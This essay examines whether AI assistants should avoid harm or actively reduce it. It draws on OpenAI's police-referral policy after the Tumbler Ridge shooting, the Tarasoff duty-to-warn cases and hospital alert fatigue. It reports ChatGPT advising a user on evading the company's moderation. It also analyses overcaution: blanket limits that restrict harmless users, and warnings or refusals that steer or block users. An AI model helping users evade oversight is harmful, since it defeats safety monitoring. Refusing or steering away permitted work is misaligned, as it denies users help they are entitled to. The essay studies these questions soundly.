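An assistant under the constraint "do no harm" need only consider how its own actions would affect people. If the café next door has a leaking boiler, the constraint gives the assistant no reason to act. The goal "reduce harm" gives it a reason to act, even against the café's owner if he ignores the leak. Because the goal can justify intervening against third parties, each newly foreseen harm expands what the assistant may do. Asimov's First Law contains both a constraint and a goal. Its ban on injuring people is the constraint, and its clause about inaction makes preventing harm a goal. The base in "Little Lost Robot" solved its problem with over-protective robots, at least for a while, by leaving out the inaction clause.

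Better forecasts also affect an assistant that is constrained not to cause harm, because it will discover more ways its own help could hurt someone. Nozick asked how small a risk must be for a person to impose it on others without violating their rights. An assistant that tolerated no risk would help with nothing, as in the paralysis argument. But a user who wants to open a restaurant can still do so if her assistant refuses to help. If the assistant instead has the goal of reducing harm and the power to block users' actions, the same forecasts give it a reason to stop her.

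The constraint alone is too weak in the boiler case. If someone else arranges the move, the assistant does no harm by staying silent, and the user may die. A developer could combine a constraint against blocking with a duty to tell the user about grave dangers and a narrow permission to report threats to other people. Nozick left open whether constraints still hold when keeping them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror".

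### OpenAI's rule for reporting users to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the graduated responses the company already uses for possible violence. ChatGPT should refuse to give instructions for violence and should direct people in distress to help. Staff who review flagged accounts can ban the user. The company may notify a teenager's parents in rare cases of acute distress, and it notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

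Such steps can fail in practice. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents, but no alerts arrived.

The rule about the police became a public issue because of one user, Jesse Van Rootselaar. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged her account because she had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated alerting the police but decided against it, and the company banned the account. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI later discovered that she had opened a second account.

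In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". She said OpenAI had since made its criteria "more flexible", because someone planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. Several months before the letter, and therefore before the shooting, the company had brought in outside experts to help refine the criteria. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found it today.

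OpenAI reported on October 30 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no countries, arrests or figures for earlier quarters. To show that referrals disrupt violent plans, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so OpenAI must have referred him before the quarter began. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

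*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes new limits on ChatGPT from the same announcement. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". It will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question looks harmless. It will also be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats.

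These changes affected different parts of the system:

| Part | June 2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm standard | Killing people is a grave harm | The same |
| Forecast | Staff assess flagged accounts | Outside experts help with hard cases, and ChatGPT is better at recognising warning signs across long conversations |
| Threshold for the police | Credible and imminent planning | Credible and imminent risk, even if the user names no target, means or time |
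| Permitted responses | Refuse, ban, refer to the police | Also end chats, pause accounts and alert parents |

OpenAI's idea of harm stayed the same while its responses became more intrusive, so limiting an AI's responses protects users only while the limits stay in place. The move from planning to risk lowered the threshold, but the experts may also have improved the forecasts. OpenAI has published too little to show how much each contributed. Its remark about the June 2025 account is weak evidence, because anyone reviewing that account today already knows what happened next. In a fairer test, reviewers who don't know the outcomes would apply the new criteria to every account the company banned for violence that month and count how many they would refer.

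### Learning or a ratchet

The change to the police rule can look like learning from a mistake. Under the old test, OpenAI missed a user who later killed eight people, and waiting for someone to state a plan will miss others. OpenAI had also begun revising its criteria before the shooting, so it was not simply reacting to bad publicity.

A company's threshold for reporting people can also ratchet down. If the company fails to report a future killer, it hears from bereaved families, ministers and courts, whereas someone wrongly reported for writing a violent short story will probably tell very few people. A company that responds to the complaints it hears will therefore keep lowering its threshold, even if each step seems reasonable.

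Suppose 100,000 accounts a year trigger the automated system, and 10 of their users will attack someone. (The numbers are invented.) A strict rule refers 100 users to the police, including 3 of the attackers. A flexible rule refers 800, including 6. The flexible rule gives the police a chance to stop three more attacks, but it also sends them to 697 more people who would have hurt nobody. If an officer makes a phone call, the flexible rule may be better. But armed police at the door can frighten people and turn a harmless situation into a dangerous one. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* also raises this risk.

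The new police rule is more plausibly an example of learning, because it corrects an identifiable gap in the old one. October's limits on discussing past attacks look more like a ratchet, because they also restrict history students who have shown no sign of wanting to hurt anyone. But those limits, like an act list, won't widen as forecasts improve.

Figures on mistaken referrals would help settle the question. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes it hasn't said which figures the reports will contain. OpenAI is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

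### The duty to warn

For fifty years, American courts have been asking when someone who hears a threat must act on it. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

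Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously endangers. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The duty applies if the therapist recognises the danger, or should have recognised it by the standards of the profession.

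Under the second condition, the duty grows with the profession's ability to predict violence. Justice Mosk agreed that this psychologist, who had predicted the danger, should have acted. But he would not have held therapists liable for failing to predict violence, because he thought such predictions too unreliable. Justice Clark, who dissented, feared that patients who couldn't count on secrecy would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, which would lead to more violence.

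Courts later extended the duty. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that it could require a hospital to obtain a patient's old records, and that warning the victim might not be enough. In 2004 a California court decided that a threat could count even if the therapist heard about it from the patient's family. But in 1985 California's legislature had limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. The threshold for the duty can therefore rise as well as fall, though in this case raising it took legislation.

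The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may decide whether anything similar applies to chatbot companies. The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). OpenAI replies that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*).

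Unlike the therapist in Tarasoff, OpenAI's reviewers did not predict an imminent attack, by O'Leary's account, so Mosk's reasoning would probably favour the company. Under the majority's test, a court would also have to ask what competent reviewers should have concluded, and reviewing chatbot conversations is too new a job to have settled standards. OpenAI's revised criteria could become part of such a standard.

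Van Dort explains that no American law currently requires companies to report credible threats of violence, although they may disclose messages in an emergency. The EU's Digital Services Act does require large platforms to inform the authorities promptly. Van Dort proposes that companies report serious threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. The company would no longer make the final decision, but a threshold would still be needed. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users will have to decide every day whether to report a threat, whereas a therapist might face that decision a few times in a career.

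### Warnings and refusals also steer people

An assistant that is only allowed to warn people can still stop more plans than one that is allowed to block them. Suppose an assistant warns about 140 of every 1,000 plans, and 5 percent of the people it warns give up their plans. Out of a million plans, people would abandon 7,000. An assistant that gave no warnings but blocked one plan in 1,000 would stop 1,000.

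The wording of a warning can change how serious a risk seems. The restaurant raises the user's risk of heart disease from 6 to 7 percent, which can also be described as an increase of about a sixth. Both descriptions are true, but the second sounds worse, and an assistant rewarded for preventing harm might learn to prefer it. It might also leave out how much she would enjoy the work. A developer can require plain percentages and a mention of the benefits, but someone still has to choose which facts come first.

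Doctors also steer people when they mention the risks of smoking, and few patients object. This comparison is a good defense of giving one warning to one user, who can check the facts, disagree and sign the lease anyway. It is less convincing when the same assistant gives the same warning to everyone who thinks of opening a restaurant, because a small push to each person could leave a city with noticeably fewer restaurants, although no one chose that result.

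A refusal constrains a user more when she has fewer alternatives. If the assistant controls her bank account and email, declining to help may stop her almost as surely as blocking the plan. In that case, the developer should hold refusals to the higher threshold used for blocking, or give her an easy way to proceed without the assistant.

Refusals can also send people elsewhere. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. After several cautious replies, she wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 percent. OpenAI offered these figures in its defence, but Mother Jones found that ChatGPT had also advised her on avoiding the company's moderation. If the figures are right, the refusals may have reduced the help she got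 from ChatGPT, but they also left OpenAI with less chance of noticing a plan.

Even silent recording can affect people who know about it. On December 3, 2026, the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases rejected a request to keep all the quoted conversations secret and allowed only narrow redactions. A user who learns that a court could publish her assistant's forecasts about her might stop telling it about her health, much as Clark feared patients would stop confiding in their therapists.

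### Alerts that people ignore

Hospitals have already tried mild warnings on a large scale. When software finds a problem with a doctor's prescription, such as an allergy, a dangerous combination or a wrong dose, it shows an alert that the doctor can usually override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2 and 96.2 percent. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* examines a more recent set of hospital records, in which staff saw 850,672 medication alerts in 2023 and overrode 98 percent of them.

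Across the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of doctors' overrides of drug alerts appropriate, often because the patient had already tolerated the drug or the doctor planned to monitor its effects. But five of the studies linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs.

Doctors who repeatedly see the same type of alert respond to it less, which researchers call alert fatigue. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes a study of two large medical centres in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013. It also warns that fatigue from one type of alert may spread to others. Similarly, a user whose assistant mentions heart disease every week could start to ignore its other messages, including one about their boiler.

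More forceful alerts worked better at the specialty hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. The hospital's system intercepted 96.9 percent of the prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level, 54.2 percent of those with a warning and 1 percent of those with a reminder. The hospital had assigned different kinds of error to each level, so the gap doesn't show the effect of forcefulness alone.

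If users ignore nearly all of a welfare assistant's warnings, and the share of harm the warnings prevent falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the threshold formula implies that the threshold for telling the user should rise from 0.1 to 1. Heart disease, at 0.2 or 0.3, would no longer be worth mentioning, but the boiler still would. A developer who thinks warnings have almost no downside may therefore allow so many that they become useless.

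Alert fatigue can be avoided. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. After a redesign cut the number of alerts by 75 percent, doctors accepted the system more readily. Alerts based on a patient's genes also did well in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts about certain painkillers, or 63 percent, and the yearly rate stayed between 60 and 66 percent from 2020 to 2024.

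A developer could apply this by fixing the number of warnings instead of the threshold. Suppose the assistant may give each user three warnings a month, for the three largest harms it foresees. If it foresees more harms after an upgrade, the smallest ones drop off the list, so the threshold rises automatically. Harms large enough for the assistant to decline to help should be exempt from the limit. The assistant would then always warn the restaurant's owner about the boiler, but would warn her about her heart only in a month with few larger dangers.
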